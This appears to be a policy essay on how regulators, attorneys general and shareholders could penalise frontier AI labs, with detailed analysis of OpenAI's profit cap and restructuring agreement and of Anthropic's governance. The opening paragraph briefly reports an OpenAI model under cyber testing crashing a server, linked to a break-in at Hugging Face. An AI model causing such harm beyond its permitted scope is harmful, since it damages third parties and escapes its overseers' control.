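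A halt on a single training run or test is most useful for incapacitation. If a regulator could have paused OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026 until the company explained why its models had crashed a server, it might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not OpenAI feared punishment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the danger here came from a model OpenAI was still testing.

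Even a narrow halt gives a lab a reason to hide problems. If reporting an incident could stop its research for 90 days, a lab might decide not to investigate possible incidents too closely, just as strict corporate liability can discourage audits. A regulator could impose a short halt, perhaps two weeks, on labs that report an incident promptly, and a much longer one on labs that conceal it. The short halt would still give inspectors time to find out what went wrong.

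## Would limits on investors' returns change a lab's behaviour?

Halting a lab hurts its customers as well as its owners. A government could instead leave the lab running and reduce what its owners earn from it. Five measures would do this.

| Measure | What it takes | Who loses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on returns | Profit above a set multiple of the investment | Investors and staff with shares | Only after great success |
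| Ban on dividends and buybacks | Access to cash, which stays in the company | Shareholders who want to be paid | While the ban lasts |
| Disgorgement | Profit from the violation | The company, and so all its shareholders | After a court ruling |
| Equity fine | A slice of the company | Existing shareholders | As soon as the company issues the new shares |
| Removal of limited liability | Shareholders' other property | Shareholders, and in some versions executives | Only if the company cannot pay its debts |

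A permanent ceiling on returns applies whether or not a lab follows the rules, so it isn't really a threat. It can only work by changing what the owners want. The other measures can be reserved for labs that break the rules, so a lab can avoid them by complying.

Disgorgement is the most familiar of the five, but it's hard to apply to a safety violation. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited it in securities cases to the wrongdoer's net profits. If a lab skipped a test and released a model a month early, a court would have to estimate what the lab would have earned by waiting. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes avoided this problem by making companies delete the product. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy face-recognition models built with users' photos. That remedy suits a model built from improperly obtained data better than a lawfully trained but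 untested model.

### How OpenAI's cap divided a fine

OpenAI capped investors' returns from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. It negotiated each investor's cap separately. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach its cap after generating $1 billion.

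Let *V* be what an investment would have earned without a cap, and *C* the cap. In this simplified version, the investor receives the smaller of *V* and *C*, and the nonprofit receives *V* − *C* if *V* exceeds *C*. The table shows what happens to TechCrunch's $10 million investment if a fine on the company reduces *V* by $300 million.

| Value before the fine | Investor loses | Nonprofit loses |
|---|---|---|
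| $800 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| $1.2 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $5 billion | Nothing | $300 million |

A fine reduces the investor's return if the lab's profits are below the cap, but comes entirely out of the nonprofit's share if profits are well above it. In the second case, the investor also gains nothing from extra profit, so they have no reason to want a violation that only makes the lab richer. They might still want an early release in order to be paid sooner.

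Under OpenAI's old structure, the nonprofit controlled the company and would have borne the whole cost of a fine in the most profitable outcomes. If OpenAI had done only moderately well, a fine would have cost the nonprofit nothing. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would bear about a quarter of a fine under the current structure.

Nobody knew in advance whether an investment's returns would reach the cap. If investors thought there was a 60% chance of staying well below it, they would have counted each dollar of a fine as an expected loss of 60 cents. That chance depended heavily on the cap's multiple. Weiss cites a rumor that returns on Microsoft's first $1 billion were capped at 20 times the investment, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* puts the caps for new investors in single digits by 2021. It also cites reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would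 double them in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change.

### Investors who profit in other ways

Weiss doubts that capping profits makes owners care more about safety. One objection is that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons. In 2023, 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide came from deals that included corporate investors. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

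A cap on shareholders' returns would not limit the profit an investor makes by selling services to the lab. Microsoft, for example, held 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring and kept access to its technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has also committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service through 2030, according to Particle News. If Microsoft made a hypothetical 20% profit on those sales, it would earn $50 billion outside the cap.

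Particle News values Microsoft's stake at about $228 billion, so the shares are still worth far more than the assumed cloud profit. But if a law capped Microsoft's return at three times the $13 billion it invested between 2019 and 2023, the shares would bring in at most $39 billion, less than the cloud contract. Weiss's objection is therefore strongest against tight caps, which are also the most likely to affect investors.

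A regulator could try to cap these other payments too. Microsoft and OpenAI have themselves capped one of them, limiting the total revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft to $38 billion (Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*). Cloud purchases are harder to limit because OpenAI gets computing it needs in return. A regulator could check for inflated prices, but Weiss points out that even a sale at a fair price gives the seller a reason to care less about its capped shares.

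Executives may have similar interests. Weiss notes reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the fusion developer Helion and the forum site Reddit. He also describes deals in which a large technology company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology, and the startup uses the license fees to repay its investors. A law limiting investors' returns would have to cover these deals, or owners could use them to take their money out.

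### Would capped owners resist safety measures?

Weiss also objects that an owner whose returns are capped has less to gain when the company does well, but can still lose money when it does badly. Such an owner may oppose a safety measure that costs money now and might pay off later.

His example is a startup called Alpha with an expected value of $100 million. Romeo and Juliette own half each, and both must agree to any safety measure. A proposed safety feature has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, for an average gain of $5 million. Juliette's returns are uncapped, so she expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. Whether Romeo supports it depends on his cap.

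| Romeo's cap | If the feature pays off | If it does not | Change in his expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | +$2.5 million |

A very high cap changes nothing. A very low cap leaves Romeo financially indifferent, so even slight concern for the public would lead him to favour what is good for society. A cap near his expected payout is harmful because it turns him against a feature that is good for both Alpha and society.

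This result depends on the safety feature being a gamble. Many safety measures work more like insurance, and releasing a model too early is often a gamble. The next table adds two invented proposals to Weiss's example and compares Juliette with Romeo under the $50 million cap.

- An early release gives an even chance of raising Alpha's value to $130 million or, after a scandal, lowering it to $80 million.
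- A safeguard removes a 10% chance of an accident. Without it, Alpha will be worth $105 million if all goes well and $55 million after an accident, which averages $100 million. With it, Alpha will be worth $103 million for certain.

| Proposal | Change for Juliette (no cap) | Change for Romeo ($50 million cap) |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's safety feature | +$2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| Early release | +$2.5 million | −$5 million |
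| Safeguard against accidents | +$1.5 million | +$2.25 million |

The same cap makes Romeo block the reckless release and value the safeguard more than Juliette does. Weiss is right that caps can reduce safety, but they may improve it more often, since racing to release a powerful model is usually a bet on a very large payoff. Nobody has measured whether decisions where a cap improves safety are more common at a frontier lab than decisions where it reduces safety.

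### Dividends, share sales and fundraising

A ban on dividends would cost Anthropic's owners almost nothing today. The company states in its prospectus that it has no plans to pay dividends in the near term (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors*, 2026). Even at a company that pays dividends, a ban would keep the money in the business, where it would support the share price.

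Such a ban could still help after an accident, because it would stop owners from withdrawing money that victims might need. *Dividends and Bank Capital in the Financial Crisis of 2007–2009* (Acharya, Gujral and colleagues, 2011) documents a similar problem at large banks, which kept paying dividends while their losses mounted and so moved money from creditors to shareholders.

Anthropic's owners get paid by selling shares. Some sold in the stock market listing, and insiders have billions more shares that they can't yet sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the November 20 closing price of $88.30, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. If a regulator extended the sales ban by a year after a serious violation, the holders would keep their shares but risk a fall in the price.

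Limits on returns would hurt ordinary employees most, because much of their savings may be in one stock. Some might leave for a competitor. Restricting only the shares of the executives responsible would avoid that harm, but it would have less effect on Anthropic's founders, who have promised most of their equity to charity, and none on an executive who owns no shares.

A ban on raising new money would affect the company directly. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The listing and the private share sale added at most $107 billion. That leaves more than $560 billion to come from sales, loans or new investors, which is over eight years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. If revenue doesn't grow fast enough, Anthropic will need investors again.

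A three-month ban on fundraising would have almost no effect on Anthropic just after its listing, but the same ban before a large payment fell due could force it to delay training a model. American securities rules already bar companies from the most common form of private fundraising after certain convictions and orders, mostly for financial misconduct. Congress could add serious safety violations to the list.

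### What payout limits did to banks

Banks face automatic limits on what they can pay out. International rules written after the 2008 financial crisis require a bank to hold an extra cushion of shareholders' money equal to 2.5% of its risk-adjusted assets. As losses reduce that cushion, the share of profits it can spend on dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses falls to 60%, then 40%, 20% and zero.

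Banks seem to try to avoid these limits. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021), in *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic*, compared American banks that entered 2020 close to the limits with banks that had more room. The banks close to the limits cut their loan commitments to small and mid-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter and were 4% more likely to end lending relationships. They did this even though regulators had encouraged banks to use their capital buffers and keep lending.

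This is some evidence that the threat of a payout limit changes behavior before anyone imposes the limit. But the banks may also have worried about looking weak to investors, and they didn't respond the way regulators wanted. A lab facing an automatic limit after, say, three reported incidents might report fewer of them. The threat would also be weaker at a lab, because bank shareholders expect regular dividends and Anthropic's don't.

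### Paying a fine in shares

Coffee proposed the equity fine in the same 1981 article that described the deterrence trap. A convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims instead of paying cash. It would keep the money it needs for wages, research and safety work, so less of the punishment would fall on employees and customers. The fine could also be much larger than the company's cash reserves.

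Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each, for a total of $100 billion, and a court wants to take 10% of it. For a company worth *V* with *N* shares, a fine of *F* requires

*N* × *F* / (*V* − *F*)

new shares, which here is 1 billion × 10 / 90, or about 111 million. The company is still worth $100 billion, but that value is now spread over 1.111 billion shares, so the price falls to $90. The existing owners have lost $10 billion and the victims' fund has gained it.

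OpenAI was worth $852 billion in early 2026, so a 10% equity fine would cost its owners about $85 billion. A 0.23% chance of that fine would be enough to cancel a $200 million gain from skipping a test. But if breaking the rules brought a lasting lead worth $50 billion, the chance would have to be more than 50%. An equity fine also can't take more than the whole company, so it couldn't match the damage from a catastrophe that costs trillions. And the shares would be worth much less if the same accident had ruined the company's prospects.

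#### Giving the shares to the OpenAI Foundation

A court might want to give the new shares to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity. The table uses The Daily Upside's ownership figures and assumes the fine does not change OpenAI's total value.

| Owner | Before the fine | If a victims' fund gets the shares | If the Foundation gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 23.4% | 33.4% |
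| Microsoft | 27% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Victims' fund | – | 10% | – |

The Foundation would gain about $63 billion from OpenAI's violation. Its safety committee can stop dangerous releases, so the gain would reward the body that had failed to prevent the harm. The Foundation's directors wouldn't receive the money, and most presumably wouldn't allow a violation to get it, but it is still a bad incentive to write into law.

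The idea has some merit, because investors and employees would pay the whole cost and an attorney general would no longer have to worry about shrinking a charity. A court could get the same benefit without rewarding the Foundation by giving it just enough new shares to keep its stake at 26% and sending the rest to victims.

Coffee also hoped that managers would fear the new block of shares, because its owner could sell it to someone who wanted to take over the company. That threat would be empty at both labs. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, however many shares other people own. At Anthropic, new Class A shares would split the same 49.9% of the general vote with the existing ones. Anthropic's founders would still lose money, since together they own about 10% of the company and a 10% equity fine would cost them about 1% of its value.

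### The windfall clause

Another way to limit owners' returns is for a lab to promise part of its future profits to the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating a share of any extremely large profits. The share would rise as the company's profits grew relative to the world economy.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to donate |
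|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would donate about $488 billion a year. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching that level, the report estimates the expected cost at about $649 million in present value. That is only 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015, so the report suggests that companies might agree to the clause while such earnings are still a remote prospect.

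O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause to share wealth and cushion job losses, not to punish labs. It would take the same amount from a careful lab as from a reckless one with the same profit. It would also have no effect yet on a lab like Anthropic, because a company would owe nothing on annual profit up to 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion when world output is roughly $120 trillion.

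The clause would weaken ordinary fines for companies in the higher bands, in much the same way as OpenAI's cap did. If fines reduced the profit on which a company calculated its donation, the recipients would bear a fifth of any fine on a company in the 20% band and half of any fine on one in the top band. A legislature could avoid this by not letting companies deduct fines from that profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered two objections. The first was that governments could tax the profits instead. The researchers accepted that this might be better, though a tax needs a political majority and its revenue is usually spent in one country. The second was that companies might find ways around the promise. OpenAI's experience adds weight to this objection, since the company replaced its own cap before the nonprofit had received anything close to the fortune the cap was supposed to send it.

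### Taking away limited liability

Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, however much harm their company does. One proposal circulated online would have a legislature respond to a disaster by naming a company and stripping it of this protection. Victims could then claim the personal property of its executives, and perhaps of its shareholders.

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, laws that declare particular people guilty and punish them without a trial. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court held that companies also have this protection. A legislature could probably avoid the problem by passing a general rule for future violations and leaving courts to decide who had broken it. Unlike a law passed after a disaster, such a rule would also give labs a clear warning.

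In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a general rule that shareholders should owe a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their stakes. If an OpenAI model caused $5 trillion of harm and the company could pay $852 billion, Microsoft would owe 27% of the rest, or about $1.1 trillion. Microsoft might be able to pay much of that, and it would have a strong reason to ask about safety beforehand. The Foundation would owe almost as much but would have little to pay with, because all its wealth is in shares of OpenAI, which would have failed.

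The research on Depression-era banks described earlier is evidence on this kind of liability, though bank shareholders' extra liability was usually limited to the face value of their shares. *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (Esty, 1998) also found that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add them as their own finances weakened. Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found a similar effect in normal times but not during widespread financial distress.

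Macey and Miller, in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992), found that the officials who wound up failed national banks recovered only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Some shareholders couldn't pay, and others had an incentive to sell their shares before the bank failed. Congress responded to such sales in 1913 by keeping shareholders liable for 60 days after they sold.

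A frontier lab's shareholders would have even more ways to escape liability than the banks' owners had. Those who expected trouble could sell to a shell company with no other assets, probably in another country. Liability for an AI catastrophe would also be unlimited and fall on investors around the world, whereas the banks' owners owed a limited sum and often lived nearby. A fixed extra liability for the largest shareholders, perhaps equal to what they invested, would be easier to collect and closer to what the bank studies tested.

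### Where would the money go?

If only some labs limit investors' returns, money may move to the labs that don't. OpenAI's caps on returns provide some evidence of this. Weiss cites a report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing its cap within two years. The Daily Upside reports that a $30 billion investment from SoftBank also depended on the restructuring. But OpenAI had already raised billions from Microsoft with caps in place, so the caps did not keep all investors away.

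A permanent cap is expensive for investors because they rely on a few huge successes to make up for many failures. Suppose $1 billion invested in a lab has a 10% chance of growing 50-fold and is otherwise lost. The investment is worth $5 billion on average without a cap, but only $2 billion if returns are capped at 20 times. A 5% chance of a 10% equity fine would reduce the uncapped value by $25 million. The threat of a fine is therefore much less likely than a permanent cap to drive away investors who expect the lab to obey the law.

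Limits on fundraising, like a halt on sales, would favor labs with rich parent companies. Equity fines would instead be harsher on those labs. Taking 10% of Alphabet for a violation by its AI lab would include a tenth of its search and advertising businesses, so a fair law would base the fine on the estimated value of the AI business alone.

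## Can charity law or public-benefit law punish a lab that abandons its mission?

A government can fine, prosecute or halt any AI lab, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written public purposes into their founding documents, and a few people have a legal right to enforce those purposes.

| Body | Who can enforce its purpose | What they can ask a court for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Mainly the attorneys general of Delaware and California | Removal of directors, repayment, a block on a deal, dissolution |
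| OpenAI Group PBC | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares | Mostly an order to stop or reverse a decision |
| Anthropic PBC | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares | Mostly an order to stop or reverse a decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic and some large, long-standing shareholders | An order that the trustees follow the trust's terms |

### What attorneys general have won against charities

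A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too hard to identify to bring a lawsuit themselves, so state attorneys general sue on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises the OpenAI Foundation, because it operates and holds assets there.

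New York's attorney general has won some of the best-known cases. In 2019 a court ordered Donald Trump to pay $2 million for misusing his charitable foundation, which had already agreed to dissolve. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the former head of the National Rifle Association, owed the association about $4.4 million, and a judge barred him from paid work there for ten years. But in 2022 the judge had refused to let the state seek the association's dissolution, because the alleged misconduct had not caused the kind of public harm that dissolution requires.

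A court would probably be just as reluctant to dissolve the OpenAI Foundation. Dissolution would also abolish the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases. Threats to remove directors or block a deal are more believable.

The closest precedent is the Milton Hershey School Trust's attempt to sell Hershey Foods in 2002. The trust, a charity, held most of the votes in the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, won a court order against the sale about six weeks after the plan became public, and the trust dropped the plan. An attorney general can therefore quickly stop a charity from giving up control of a business.

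But Fisher was running for governor, and Hershey residents feared job losses. Klick and Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and did nothing for the needy children the trust served. An elected official who acts in the name of a charity's purpose may actually be protecting the local economy.

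### Taking away the tax exemption

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could revoke the OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption. The Foundation holds $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights. Without the exemption, it might owe the 21% federal corporate tax on nearly all of that value when it sold them, a loss of up to $35 billion. OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing, so the penalty would come entirely out of money meant for charity.

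The IRS could also reclassify the Foundation as a private foundation, which, according to Slashdot, it currently is not. Private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. For this one, that would be roughly $8 billion, some 200 times what it gave away in 2025. Private foundations also generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so the Foundation might have to give up some of its control over OpenAI. That would weaken the body that is supposed to restrain the company.

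People who believe strongly in what they are doing may accept the penalty. The IRS revoked the tax exemption of Bob Jones University, a Christian institution, in 1976 because of its racial policies, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1983. The university kept its ban on interracial dating until 2000.

A narrower tax applies to insiders who take too much from a charity. They owe 25% of the excess, and another 200% if they don't return it. The tax punishes the people responsible without taking the charity's money, but it covers self-enrichment, not a reckless release.

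### What shareholders of a PBC can enforce

Delaware lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At the closing price on November 20, 2026, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, so listing its shares reduced the stake needed to sue by a factor of about 15,000, to $2 million. OpenAI Group has not listed, so its shareholders still need 2%, or about $17 billion of shares at its valuation of $852 billion.

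Winning is much harder than getting into court. A court will uphold the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Even if the directors lost, those without a conflict would rarely owe damages, so the plaintiff could usually hope only for an order stopping or reversing the decision. No plaintiff appears to have won such an order since Delaware created PBCs in 2013.

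The public can't sue a public benefit corporation for abandoning its mission, because the directors owe no legal duty to the people the company affects. Enforcement depends on shareholders, who have the least reason to sue when abandoning the mission is profitable. If a lab skips a safety test and its share price rises, a shareholder who sues would be challenging a decision that made them richer.

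The $2 million threshold does let people with other motives sue. An advocacy group could buy the shares, sue, and sell them afterwards, so its main expense would be legal fees. But shareholders who think Anthropic is too cautious can use the same rule to argue that its directors have given profit too little weight.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's 2024 restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

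On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. On May 15, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions". By then, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI's board had already decided to keep the nonprofit in control, dropping the part of the plan that the petitioners most disliked.

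Neither attorney general had to sue. OpenAI wanted their agreement because investors had tied billions of dollars to the restructuring, and a long court fight would have delayed that money even if OpenAI had won. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. The department has an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI also faced Elon Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign. But only the attorneys general could both block the deal and settle the matter by agreeing to it.

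Some critics wanted the attorneys general to go much further. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which included more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI's assets to go to an independent charity. CalMatters reported that the coalition cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion to a for-profit in the 1990s produced two health foundations with about $3 billion between them.

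The Blue Cross approach would have removed the conflict between running a charity and running a business, but the new charity would have had no say over OpenAI's models. Jennings and Bonta kept the Foundation in charge, which preserved a way to stop a dangerous release but left the Foundation with directors who also sit on the company's board.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's nonprofit and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27. Jennings issued a separate "statement of no objection" with largely the same conditions. The table lists the main terms of the California agreement and the weak point in each.

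| Subject | Main term | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and can remove them | The Foundation's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
| Safety decisions | The company's charter makes directors consider only the mission | OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds | The contract behind its approval right is not public |
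| Major changes | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker special shares or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general gets a warning but no veto |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | All the others can sit on both boards |
| Reporting | OpenAI Group publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The agreement does not list what the report must contain |

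Twenty-one days is about half the time Fisher needed to stop the Hershey sale. But Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the notice doesn't count until it includes all the important facts. The office could then ask a judge to block the change before it happened.

The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and lists no penalties. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta would presumably ask the court to order compliance. OpenAI would face fines for contempt only if it then disobeyed the order. A company that expects this loses little by putting off compliance until someone sues.

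Bonta would also have to sue the nonprofit Foundation, because it and the attorney general are the only parties to the agreement. If the Foundation's subsidiary caused the problem, the claim would be that the Foundation had failed to make it comply.

Most of the terms specify who has power but not how they must use it. For example, OpenAI agreed to put the rule about considering only the mission in the company's charter, and it did. If the directors released a model to please investors, OpenAI could argue that it had still kept this promise, and Bonta would probably have to rely on the general duties that charity law places on the Foundation's directors.

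Bonta's most powerful option may be to reopen the restructuring. He agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and left out nothing important. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the condition had not been met. But a court would be less willing to undo the deal as more investors bought shares relying on it, especially after a stock market listing.

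The agreement's first term is about keeping both headquarters in California, and according to its preamble, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and adds more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. As with Hershey, the official who enforces the mission also wants the business to stay and grow. Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack.

### Has OpenAI kept the agreements?

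Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in early September 2026.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases; the headquarters are still in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors who sit on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
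| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the first mission report |

Even these critics found no clear breach. But in nearly half the cases they presumed compliance or couldn't tell, because the evidence was not public. The attorneys general can see more, since OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, but nobody has published what they discuss.

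OpenAI has since met the one-year deadline for a second director, with about seven weeks to spare. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. California's text asks for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was new. Delaware's version, however, simply requires two directors who are not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review published a year after the deal, accepts that he meets the requirement.

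*OpenAI Report Card* still calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. Those nine can outvote the other two. Christiano may have more influence inside the committee, where technical knowledge matters. He is hardly a loyalist, having written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

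#### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is still the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, that it formally asked for two delays. OpenAI has also said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The committee may have had the authority to intervene earlier. The agreement specifically mentions halting releases, but it also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions in both developing and deploying models. If that covers tests of unreleased models, the committee could have stopped the cyber tests in July. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract, which would settle the question.

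By early September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain points out that it still had no chief executive and apparently no staff for the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

A shortage of staff would be easy to fix, because OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reasons are that the Foundation's directors haven't asked for more or don't think they need more. Penalizing the company would not change that. An attorney general would instead have to persuade a court that the directors were neglecting their duties.

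#### The missing report

OpenAI had not published its first mission report by early September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" without naming a date, but the first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October. If OpenAI is late, Bonta could ask the court to order publication, but he could not collect a fine under the agreement.

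#### Deals with insiders

The easiest charity cases to prove involve insiders who profit, and campaigners say they have found some at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta to investigate. The coalition had also asked him in May 2026 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project.

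Neither attorney general has announced that any of these deals broke the law. A company may buy from a business its directors own if the price is fair and people without a stake approve the deal. Cerebras dealt with the company, not the charity, so an attorney general would need to show that the Foundation's directors had failed to supervise. Still, a judge can compare the price of chips with the market price far more easily than decide whether a new model benefits humanity.

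### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit was the first attempt to hold a frontier lab's leaders liable for abandoning a charitable mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

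The sums were large because Musk's side claimed a share of OpenAI's growth, not just his original donations. Its expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 16% of the company at its $852 billion valuation, to Musk's $38 million. An order to give up gains could also have applied to individuals such as Brockman, who disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

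If a lab thought a court might order it to pay $134 billion for breaking a rule, a 0.15% chance of that order would be enough to cancel a $200 million gain, and a 37% chance would cancel a $50 billion one. No fine in American AI law is nearly that large. If OpenAI Group paid the money to the Foundation, the Group's other shareholders would bear about $99 billion of the cost, so the remedy would work much like an equity fine that benefits the Foundation.

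The court never ruled on any of this because a nine-person jury decided on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and the jury deliberated for less than two hours. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed its profit caps.

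The jury's verdict arrived an hour into Wazzan's testimony about remedies. It was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or how much of the later growth belonged to the charity. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would appeal, but there appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

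Musk was an awkward person to enforce a charity's mission because he owned a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Rivals have the money and motive to investigate a lab, which most charities' supporters lack. But rivals also gain from a lawsuit whether or not the charity does, which is one reason the law leaves enforcement mainly to attorneys general.

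Attorneys general also have longer to sue. California's has ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so the state could in principle sue until 2029 over events in 2019. Bonta has promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, but the agreement otherwise reserves his rights. The dismissal of Musk's case therefore does not rule out a similar claim by the state against OpenAI's leaders.

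### Is there an equivalent for Anthropic?

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general represents humanity's interests in its affairs. Anthropic did not have to negotiate with an attorney general before it listed its shares and gave its founders extra votes. OpenAI would have to notify two states before making a comparable change to the Foundation's rights.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue an aim and has no individual beneficiaries who could complain. The lawyers who designed it explained in 2023 that Anthropic could enforce its terms, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is supposed to oversee both. If the trustees stopped caring about the mission and this suited Anthropic and its investors, nobody with the right to sue would have much reason to do so.

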